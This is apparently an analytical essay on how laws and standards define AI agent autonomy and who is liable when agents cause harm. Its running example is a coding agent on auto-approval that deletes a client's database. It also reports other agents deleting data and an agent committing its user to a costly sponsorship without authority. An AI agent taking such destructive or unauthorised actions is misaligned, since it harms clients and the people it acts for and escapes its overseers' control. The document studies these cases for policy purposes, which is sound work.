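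With the default settings, the agent would have asked before each command, so it would have seemed much less autonomous, but the outcome might have been the same. In a long session, the user could have seen dozens of prompts before the one for the deletion, and by that stage about 95% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. A user handling a real client's data would probably be more careful than a paid tester, but few people stay attentive enough to review every change, as the manual requires.

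The experts in Shao and colleagues' study rated most of a computer programmer's tasks H1. Those ratings cover the ordinary tasks of the occupation, such as revising or repairing a program, so they don't justify leaving the agent alone to delete a client's records. The manual's instruction to review everything implies a level closer to H4 or H5.

All these tests also take the user's point of view. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that the person using a workplace AI system may not have chosen its level of autonomy and may not be responsible for the consequences. In the example, the user did choose auto-approval, but the client who lost the records had no say in how closely anyone supervised the agent.

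## How laws and official guidance define autonomy

Whether an AI agent counts as autonomous in law depends on which law applies. Few legal texts grade autonomy as researchers' scales do. Most set a threshold, so that a rule applies only to systems that work with enough independence from people. Above that threshold, a chatbot that drafts one paragraph and an agent that manages servers overnight often have the same legal status. The threshold varies widely. The European Union's AI Act requires so little independence that ordinary chatbots qualify, while an international standard on AI terminology requires so much that probably no commercial agent does.

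### The AI Act's definition

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act doesn't list these levels. An AI system may adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

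The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret "some" independence so broadly that they exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system that waits for a person to enter data and then produces a recommendation has enough independence, because nobody specified the exact output. It doesn't need to act on the recommendation, run unattended or have access to tools.

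In practice, the inference requirement excludes far more software than the autonomy requirement. The European Commission excludes chess programs that rely on classical search rules from the definition of an AI system, although they can choose every move in a game without help. A script that copies a database each night may run for years without anyone looking at it, but it isn't an AI system if people wrote all the rules it follows. The Act therefore covers a chatbot that stops after every reply but not the script, even though the script is more autonomous when measured by running time.

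The guidelines also distinguish recommendations from decisions. A recruitment system that suggests a candidate to a manager makes a recommendation. If software applies the suggestion without human intervention, it becomes a decision. An agent's approval setting can therefore change whether its output is a recommendation or a decision. But Article 3(1) lists both, so the setting doesn't affect whether the agent is an AI system.

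The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission expects the vast majority of systems that meet the definition to face no requirements under the Act, because most of the Act's duties depend on how people use a system.

### Agents without a category of their own

The EU AI Act does not define "AI agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an official answer from 2026, says the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models cover agents, so the rules for both apply. It also calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary".

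*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the omission as deliberate, because legislators chose to regulate what systems do instead of how engineers build them. It interprets "varying levels of autonomy" as covering everything from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that carry out many steps alone. The duties that apply to an agent then depend on where it is used, what actions it takes and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, the Act's category for uses that could seriously harm people's safety or rights. An agent with the same architecture that summarizes meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI.

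This approach is awkward for developers of general-purpose agents, who can't know in advance how customers will use them. Nannini and colleagues suggest that these developers either rule out high-risk uses, in both the contract and the software, or design for the strictest rules they can foresee. A customer who turns a general agent into a CV screener can also become its "provider", the Act's term for the party with most of the developer's duties.

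Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organization, concluded that the technical standards under development would probably not fully address the risks from agents. They themselves conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

### Where the Act treats autonomy as a degree

Autonomy has a second role in the rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models inside most agents. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it, and the European Commission can also designate models individually. The Commission's *Recital 111* lists a model's "level of autonomy and scalability" among the criteria for designation, along with the tools it can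 use, its training data and its number of users. According to the Commission's answer on agents, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The provider of a designated model must test it for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

"Autonomy" in this rule means something close to capability. The Commission is judging the model, which can be used in thousands of agents with different settings. It has no reason to classify the model differently because one agent asks before each command and another doesn't.

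Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to using autonomy as a scale. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight of a high-risk system must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must build suitable oversight measures into the system or identify ones for the deployer to take. Its overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it in a safe state.

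These requirements are hard for an agent to meet. According to Staufer and colleagues, two browser agents gave users no way to get involved during a task. Those agents would probably fail the requirements if a company used them to screen job applicants. An agent with a stop button might also fail if stopping it could leave a database only partly moved.

The Act still has no formula for matching oversight to autonomy. Nannini and colleagues suggest setting oversight for each action, so the same type of decision could need closer oversight on one occasion than on another, depending on the model's confidence and whom the decision affects. This seems more workable than assigning one grade to a whole agent. But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover a highly autonomous agent in a low-risk use.

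Nor do the high-risk rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act partly because the technical standards were late. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates as amended:

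| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the first prohibitions |
| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| December 2, 2026 | Prohibitions added by the 2026 amendments |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
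| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

### "Solely automated" decisions

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, whether a decision counts as automated depends on how much a person contributed to it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually demand that a human review the decision.

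Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" at the end, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

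In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test when ruling on drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as solely automated.

A decision may still count as automated when a person at a second company makes the final choice. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank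 would be unable to explain the score and the agency would have no duty to do so.

Under the judgment, an agent that only gives advice could still count in law as making the decision. How far this extends is unclear, because the court did not say how heavily someone must rely on a score and left the facts of the case to the German court.

Britain has since written the idea into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Unlike the AI Act's definition, this test accounts for approval fatigue. A user who clicks "approve" without reading is not involved in any useful sense, even though the agent waits for their approval each time.

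### Electronic agents in American contract law

American law defined software agents long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic messages "without review or action by an individual". The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has almost the same definition but adds that there must be no such review or action "at the time of the action or response", so a program still qualifies if someone checks its work the next morning.

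The definition serves a narrow purpose. Before these laws, a company might have argued that it had no contract because its computer had placed the order and no person had agreed. Under the uniform act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. E-SIGN has a similar rule but requires that the agent's action be legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

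The threshold is low in a different way from the AI Act's. The definition doesn't require inference or any intelligence, so a vending machine's payment software could be an electronic agent. The drafters' official comment says that future electronic agents might "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. So in 1999 the drafters already separated unattended operation from autonomy and based their definition on unattended operation.

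### AI definitions in state laws

California's general definition of AI, adopted in 2024, closely resembles the EU's. It covers an engineered or machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The state uses this wording in several laws, including AB 316, which concerns civil liability for harm involving AI. Texas left autonomy out of the definition in its 2025 AI law but kept the part about inference. It is hard to think of a system that the Texas definition covers and California's does not, which suggests that the phrase about autonomy has very little effect on which systems count as AI.

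California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, describes autonomy more precisely, though it doesn't use the word. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under that definition, one way a model can create such a risk is by committing a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

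The state's privacy regulator has come closer to the GDPR. Its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is more useful than a phrase about varying levels of autonomy, because a business can check whether its employees meet each condition.

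### The strict definition and the broad one

Engineers and lawyers who want a neutral definition often turn to ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which two international standards bodies published to supply vocabulary for other standards. It defines an autonomous system as one that can change its intended domain of use or its goals without external intervention, control or oversight.

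An agent that runs for a week without supervision doesn't meet this definition if its goal came from a user. It would have to be able to change its own goal, for example from fixing software to trading shares, without anyone being able to prevent it. Any less independent system is "automated" to some degree, and the standard has a separate table of automation levels that resembles SAE's. The highest level below autonomy is full automation, where a system can complete its entire mission without outside help.

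Nannini and colleagues use "full autonomy" to mean this level of full automation, and they regard the stricter kind of autonomy as science fiction. That may be too dismissive, because the overnight agent in *GenericAgent* chose tasks, which is not far from changing goals. However, that agent would still not meet the stricter definition's conditions on control and oversight.

The ISO/IEC 22989 definition usefully reserves "autonomous" for systems no longer under human direction, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also proposes, and gives engineers a different word for everything else, but hardly anyone else uses the words this way. A company could truthfully describe an agent that deletes databases without asking as "not autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989". The Commission's guidelines cite the standard when they define inference but not when they define autonomy.

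The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest definition of autonomy. Its 2024 explanatory memorandum describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated tasks to it. Human supervision can come at any stage, including design and monitoring. The AI Act took much of its wording from the OECD, with one change. The OECD defines an AI system and then notes in a separate sentence that such systems vary in their autonomy. EU legislators included autonomy in the definition itself, so the Commission later had to explain how much autonomy a system needs to qualify.

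According to Nannini and colleagues, a February 2026 OECD paper recommends distinguishing AI agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. Treating autonomy as a separate property avoids using a single grade to represent all four.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, an organization can adjust an agent's autonomy through the instructions it gives the agent and the degree of human involvement. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one that may use its own judgement. Human involvement ranges from a person who carries out the agent's proposals to one who only observes, similar to the range in Feng and colleagues' scale.

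The framework also connects autonomy to particular actions. It advises organizations to set checkpoints that require a person's approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It warns that people may approve too readily, and recommends training them and checking that their oversight works. The framework is voluntary, but it gives companies a clearer idea of what to change than any of the other official texts.

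In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it asked for comments on how to secure agents, which it described as generative models with software that lets them take a range of discretionary actions. It was mainly interested in agents that can make lasting changes outside their own systems. In February it launched an agent standards initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and security research. It has also proposed work on how organizations should identify agents and control what they can access.

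These projects deal mostly with permission. NIST's wider framework for managing AI risk repeats that AI systems operate with "varying levels of autonomy", without defining the levels. Addressing permission before defining autonomy may be sensible, because a company can limit an agent's access without first agreeing on how autonomous the agent is.

### How a standard gains legal weight

Standards are normally voluntary, but a legislature can refer to one in a law, and the standard's wording then helps determine who has broken that law. California, for example, tied its rule on naming driving features to the April 2021 edition of J3016.

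The AI Act works less directly, through harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard covering particular requirements of the Act. Their experts draft it and national bodies vote on it. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system that conforms to the standard is then "presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements the standard covers. A provider can comply in another way but must justify it, so most companies will probably follow the standard.

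Only one standard for the Act, EN 18286, has gained legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard published in support of the Act. Its legal effect began on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers a provider's internal procedures for managing quality, so following it creates no presumption that an agent has adequate human oversight.

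The standards that matter more for autonomy were still in development in October. According to Nannini and colleagues, a draft on risk management requires providers to consider a system's level of autonomy, and another covers human oversight. A third, on cybersecurity, lists agents that can run any code as a risk and gives the example of an email agent that needs permission only to read messages, not to send or delete them. The European Parliament notes that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

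ISO/IEC 22989 has no such status. It became a European standard in June 2023, as CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2023) records, but a standard creates a presumption only once its reference is published in the Official Journal. The ISO vocabulary could still gain some force if a harmonised standard adopted it. If the risk management standard used "level of autonomy" in the ISO sense, providers could report that their agents had none, and any requirement based on that term would achieve nothing. Those agents would still fall under the Act, however, because a standard can help a provider meet legal requirements but can't change the Act's definition of an AI system.

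Outsiders have little chance to notice such a problem early. Nannini and colleagues could not quote most of the drafts because they were confidential. Confidentiality matters here because a definition that shifts duties from one company to another is a political choice, even in a technical document. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how these standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

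### The example agent

The table applies each text to the example agent, first with its default settings and then with auto-approval on, as it was when the agent deleted the client's customer records. Each law is assumed to apply where the firm is.

| Text | Condition or measure | Default settings | Auto-approval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(1) | Some independence, plus inference | AI system | AI system |
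| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk use | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| AI Act, systemic risk | The underlying model's capabilities and reach | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect on a person | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Electronic agent laws | No review or action by an individual | Probably not an electronic agent | Electronic agent |
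| California and Texas AI definitions | Inference, with varying autonomy in California | AI | AI |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Can change its own domain or goals | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| OECD memorandum | Degree of action without human involvement | Lower | Higher |
| Singapore's framework | Instructions and human involvement | Person approves each command | Person observes at most |
| NIST's request for comments | Can make lasting changes outside its own system | Covered | Covered |

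Auto-approval changes only three rows. Two are guidance that nobody has to follow, and the third is the contract law definition. With the default settings, an individual reviews each command, so the agent probably isn't acting as an electronic agent. With auto-approval, it is. If it had bought extra storage during those 40 minutes, the firm could not have avoided the contract merely because no employee saw the order. But the definition doesn't apply to the deletion, which wasn't a contract.

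Under the AI Act, the agent is an AI system whether or not anyone approves its commands. It isn't high-risk, because writing software for a client is not among the listed uses, so Article 14, which does not apply yet, would not cover it anyway. If the firm used the same agent to help run a power grid, the auto-approval setting would matter a great deal, because Article 14 requires oversight to reduce risks, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Many users of coding agents turn on auto-approval, so a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable, and an instruction in the manual to review every change would be a weak safeguard.

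Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply when an AI agent deletes a whole set of records by mistake, because the deletion is not a decision about any of the people in the records. If the records contained personal data, the GDPR's rules on data breaches would apply instead, because they cover accidental loss whether an agent or an employee caused it.

Suppose instead that the agent had closed the accounts of customers it suspected of fraud. With auto-approval, those decisions would be solely automated. With the default settings, the user would have approved each closure, which looks like human involvement. But if the user had stopped reading the prompts after the first 50, a court could follow the Amsterdam judges, call the approvals symbolic and treat these decisions as solely automated too.

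## Who is liable when the definitions disagree

After the example agent deleted the customer records, the client could sue the firm it had hired, either for breach of contract or in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for harm even when they have no contract. The client could also sue the developer in tort. If the firm had to pay the client, it could try to recover the money from the developer. A different account of the agent's autonomy matters in each claim, so the developer could win one argument because of its manual but lose another because of its advertising.

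The Ninth Circuit has remarked that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so most of what follows applies older rules to new facts.

### Blaming the agent

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. In the example, both the developer and the firm lose this defence. The law doesn't define "autonomously", but this matters little because the defence fails whichever meaning the defendant has in mind.

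AB 316 does not make anyone liable, though. The client must still prove its case, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others share the fault. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature (2025) amended the bill that September to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow.

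AB 316 is narrow because it mainly prevents a defendant from blaming the software, and the same facts can still support a permitted argument. If an agent deletes records, the developer can't argue that the agent did it by itself, but can argue that the user turned off the approval prompts. The firm can argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion.

It is unclear how often defendants had tried to avoid liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with this defence and cited one attempt, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before travelling.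 In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees.

The committee's analysis quotes a BBC article in which Air Canada calls the chatbot a "separate legal entity". In the decision, those words are the tribunal's own summary of the airline's argument. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but few judges are likely to disagree with it on this point.

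### What care was reasonable

Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take to prevent foreseeable harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Soder, Smakman, Dunlop and Sussman, explains that courts judge reasonable care partly from industry standards, official guidance and research on how people use technology. The user's actual control over the agent therefore matters more than the role the developer intended for them.

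The firm's user had considerable control before the agent started and almost none afterwards. The user could have given the agent a copy of the data, withheld permission to delete anything, or checked the backups. Each precaution would have been a small burden compared with losing the client's records. The firm would also struggle to argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, because the press had widely reported similar deletions by Replit's and Cursor's agents.

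The developer could also have foreseen the deletion, since many experienced users of coding agents turn on auto-approval. It could have made the agent ask before deleting live data even with auto-approval on. Singapore's voluntary framework recommends a human checkpoint before permanent deletions, and a court could treat that as evidence of what careful companies do.

The developer would defend itself by citing the manual's instruction to "review every change". This is useful evidence against the firm, but it is unclear whether the user should review each change before or after the agent makes it. Reviewing a deletion afterwards doesn't restore the records. If the developer meant beforehand, it had also built a setting that made this impossible.

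The firm's position would be worse under the default settings, because its user would have approved the deletion. The firm could cite Anthropic's evidence of approval fatigue, and a court might then put part of the fault on a developer that relied on prompts it knew people ignored. But most judges would probably start from the fact that the user could have refused.

Courts can divide fault, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and the driver. But the client may have trouble suing the developer for negligence. In many places negligence law doesn't normally compensate people for purely financial losses, and courts have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The client can avoid this problem by suing the firm under their contract, so the firm is easier to sue even if the developer was more careless.

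### Defects and warnings

Under product liability law, the client would have to prove that the product was defective but, at least in principle, would not have to prove that the developer was careless. In the United States it has long been uncertain whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI companions, to proceed, but did not rule on liability.

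American courts often judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm. Obvious alternatives for the example agent include asking the user to approve only deletions, or a delay during which the user can restore deleted data. Whether the developer describes its agent as supervised or autonomous matters little to that comparison. The description matters more to a claim that the developer failed to warn users, where the manual is the developer's best evidence. The firm could answer that a warning to review changes isn't a warning that auto-approval allows the agent to delete live records.

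The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the maker presents the product and its foreseeable uses, which can include misuse through lapses of concentration. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person, although a court may reduce the compensation if that person was partly at fault.

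This test is much better for users than one based on design intent. It would make the developer responsible for the expectations that the term "autonomous software engineer" created, and for users who stop reading prompts.

But the client in the example can't use the directive, because only individuals can claim under it, and it covers their lost data only if they didn't use the data professionally. A person whose AI agent destroyed their family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, but a company that lost its customer list has to rely on contract or national negligence law. Negligence law still varies between countries because in 2025 the European Commission dropped its proposal for common rules on fault-based AI liability.

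### Advertising and reliance

Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation because he had relied on false information that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make accurate. Air Canada pointed out that its website also had a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another.

The firm could make a similar claim against the developer. The firm read that the agent was an autonomous software engineer, believed it, and saw no need to check the advertisement against the manual. The firm's understanding of "autonomous" is therefore central to the claim. In the California DMV's case against Tesla, it was enough that a reasonable person would have misunderstood the advertising, but the firm would also have to show that it relied on the advertisement and lost money as a result.

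Reliance is the weak part of this claim. Nothing warned Moffatt that the chatbot was wrong, whereas the firm's user saw a request for approval before every command until they turned the requests off. A software business should have questioned why a product advertised as an autonomous engineer kept requesting approval. But finding a setting that stops the requests could easily confirm the impression the advertisement gave. The outcome would probably depend on what the product displayed when the user turned the requests off. The client can't bring this claim because it never relied on the advertisement.

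### Whose act it was

In law, an "agent" is a person or company with authority to act for another, called the principal. The principal is usually responsible for what the agent does with that authority, as an employer is for what its employees do at work. Software is not a person, so it can't be an agent in this sense, and courts have to decide which person or company acted through it.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American case. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow this, and Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party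 Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the district court's view was that Amazon had not authorized the access and that its customers' permission made no difference.

On appeal, the judges were unsure who had entered Amazon's computers. According to Stockopedia's report of the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

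The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. It held that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person" under the statute, and that it was the user who accessed Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the result to how Perplexity built the product. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court was also concerned that reading a criminal statute broadly could make ordinary users criminals. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does.

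By this reasoning, if the example agent ran on the user's laptop and sent commands from it, the user accessed the database. If the agent ran on the developer's servers and connected from there, a court might decide that the developer accessed it. Neither answer depends on how long the agent ran unattended or who approved its commands. Ropes & Gray thinks that greater autonomy could change the analysis, but so far the location of the software has mattered more.

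Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling, expects courts to examine what AI companies do to help their users. With enough help, the company would count as the one who acted, but nobody has yet defined how much is enough. Goldman also points out that if Perplexity didn't access Amazon, Perplexity's users did, and Amazon might be able to sue them.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a software company can become responsible for decisions made with its product. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and says he was rejected every time. He claims the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday as the employers' legal agent. According to his complaint, the software took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than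 simply applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

The two cases concern different statutes, so they don't necessarily conflict, even though the user was responsible for the software's acts in one and the software company might be in the other. The anti-hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer, while employment law makes an employer's agents answerable for hiring decisions that the employer delegates to them. Under the *Mobley* theory, it matters how much of the decision the software made, which comes closer to making autonomy relevant. But the theory doesn't extend easily to a deleted database, because no similar statute covers the firm's work for its client.

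Attribution is fairly simple for the client's claim against the firm. The firm promised to do the work and chose to use an agent, so it can't avoid the promise by blaming the software. Attribution is harder when an agent makes a new promise to an outsider. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) recounts a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost 4,000 euros to attend.

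No court ruled on that bargain. American law allows an "electronic agent" to form a contract without anyone reviewing it, which would help the organizers. Heyneman could answer that he had authorized meetings, not a sponsorship. But the organizers had no way of knowing that, and businesses couldn't rely on AI agents if customers could always disown what their agents agreed to.

### Terms of service

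The Ninth Circuit said its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating its customers' access through its terms of service, and Amazon has relied on those terms ever since. On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that draws on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling was limited to the evidence then before the court, so new evidence about how Comet works could matter a great deal.

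Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Users saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. The user and the website disagree about who can give an agent permission. A customer might let an agent use their account even though their contract with Amazon may forbid it.

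Ropes & Gray describes how such a contract was enforced against hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit ruled in hiQ's favour under the anti-hacking law, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

An agent's developer can use a contract in a similar way. Suppose the example agent's terms make the user responsible for everything the agent does and limit the developer's liability to the fees paid in the past year. Courts often enforce such terms between businesses. The firm might then owe its client the full value of the records and recover only a few hundred dollars from the developer. The terms would make the user the supervisor, as the manual was meant to, whether or not the user is able to supervise.

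The firm's client never agreed to the developer's terms, so they can't prevent the client from suing the developer. The terms also may not protect the developer from the firm's claims if the developer lied about the product. But in most ordinary disputes between developers and business customers, a paragraph in the terms will probably matter more than any definition of autonomy.

### Moving liability as autonomy rises

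In a brief for Interface, a European think tank, Soder and colleagues argue that liability should follow control. They grade agents from Level 1 to Level 5 by how general an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and systems it can access. Users would remain largely liable at the low levels. Developers would bear more of the liability at Level 5, where an agent pursues open-ended goals with little oversight. Soder and colleagues count everyone who builds the model or the surrounding software as "developers" and suggest making them jointly responsible, so that a victim need not work out which company caused the fault. They also suggest that some Level 5 agents might justify strict liability, which would make developers liable even if they had been careful.

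The brief is inconsistent about when liability begins to shift away from users. According to its summary, users are liable at Levels 1 and 2, and responsibility begins to shift at Levels 3 and 4. In the main text, liability stays with users through Level 3 and shifts away from them at Level 4. With its default settings, the example agent is arguably at Level 3, because it can do a lot but needs approval for each command. Whether its developer should expect to share liability therefore depends on which part of the brief a court follows.

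Interface bases the proposal on British law for automated vehicles. The 2024 Act has a single threshold, since a vehicle either has a feature authorized as self-driving or it doesn't. Interface describes the law as using levels of autonomy, but also acknowledges in its brief that liability shifts at a threshold. British law therefore supports the general idea that people shouldn't answer for driving they weren't doing, but not a gradual transfer of liability over five levels.

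The other conditions that make the British scheme fair are harder to transfer to agents. The government checks a vehicle before its user is freed from responsibility for the driving, and Interface concedes that nobody does this for agents. It infers that users must take more care in choosing an agent, and that developers must tell them more about its abilities and safety. British drivers must also have insurance. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The example agent's client has no such insurer.

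The 2018 Act contains a better model for auto-approval than the levels do. The person in charge of a car can't claim from the insurer for an accident caused wholly by their own negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate. Other victims can still claim. Under the same rule, the client in the example would receive compensation, and the firm would bear its own losses if it had been careless to switch on auto-approval near live records.

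Without a rule like this, liability based on levels would reward carelessness. The user raised the agent's level by changing one setting, and the developer would become more liable because its customer ignored the manual. To avoid this, Interface would keep users responsible for choosing an agent sensibly and overseeing it, so that both sides bear some responsibility. This is sensible, but it means that the level alone can't determine who is liable.

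Tying liability to autonomy levels also gives developers a reason to label their products low. If liability stays with users up to Level 3, a developer can add approval prompts, call the agent Level 3 and still advertise it as autonomous. Makers of driving features have a similar incentive to call a capable feature Level 2. Interface expects developers to favour Level 3 or 4 designs with explicit control points, and counts this as a benefit because users would gain real opportunities to intervene. A well-placed prompt before a bank transfer does give users that opportunity, but when they have already answered dozens of prompts in an afternoon, another one mostly produces a record that they agreed.

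Defenders of autonomy levels can reply that levels make duties predictable. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer learns only after a trial what reasonable care required, and juries may disagree. With published levels, a developer would know which safeguards to build, a customer would know what to supervise, and an insurer could set a price. Interface argues that developers would have little incentive to give users meaningful control if courts ignored the differences between levels.

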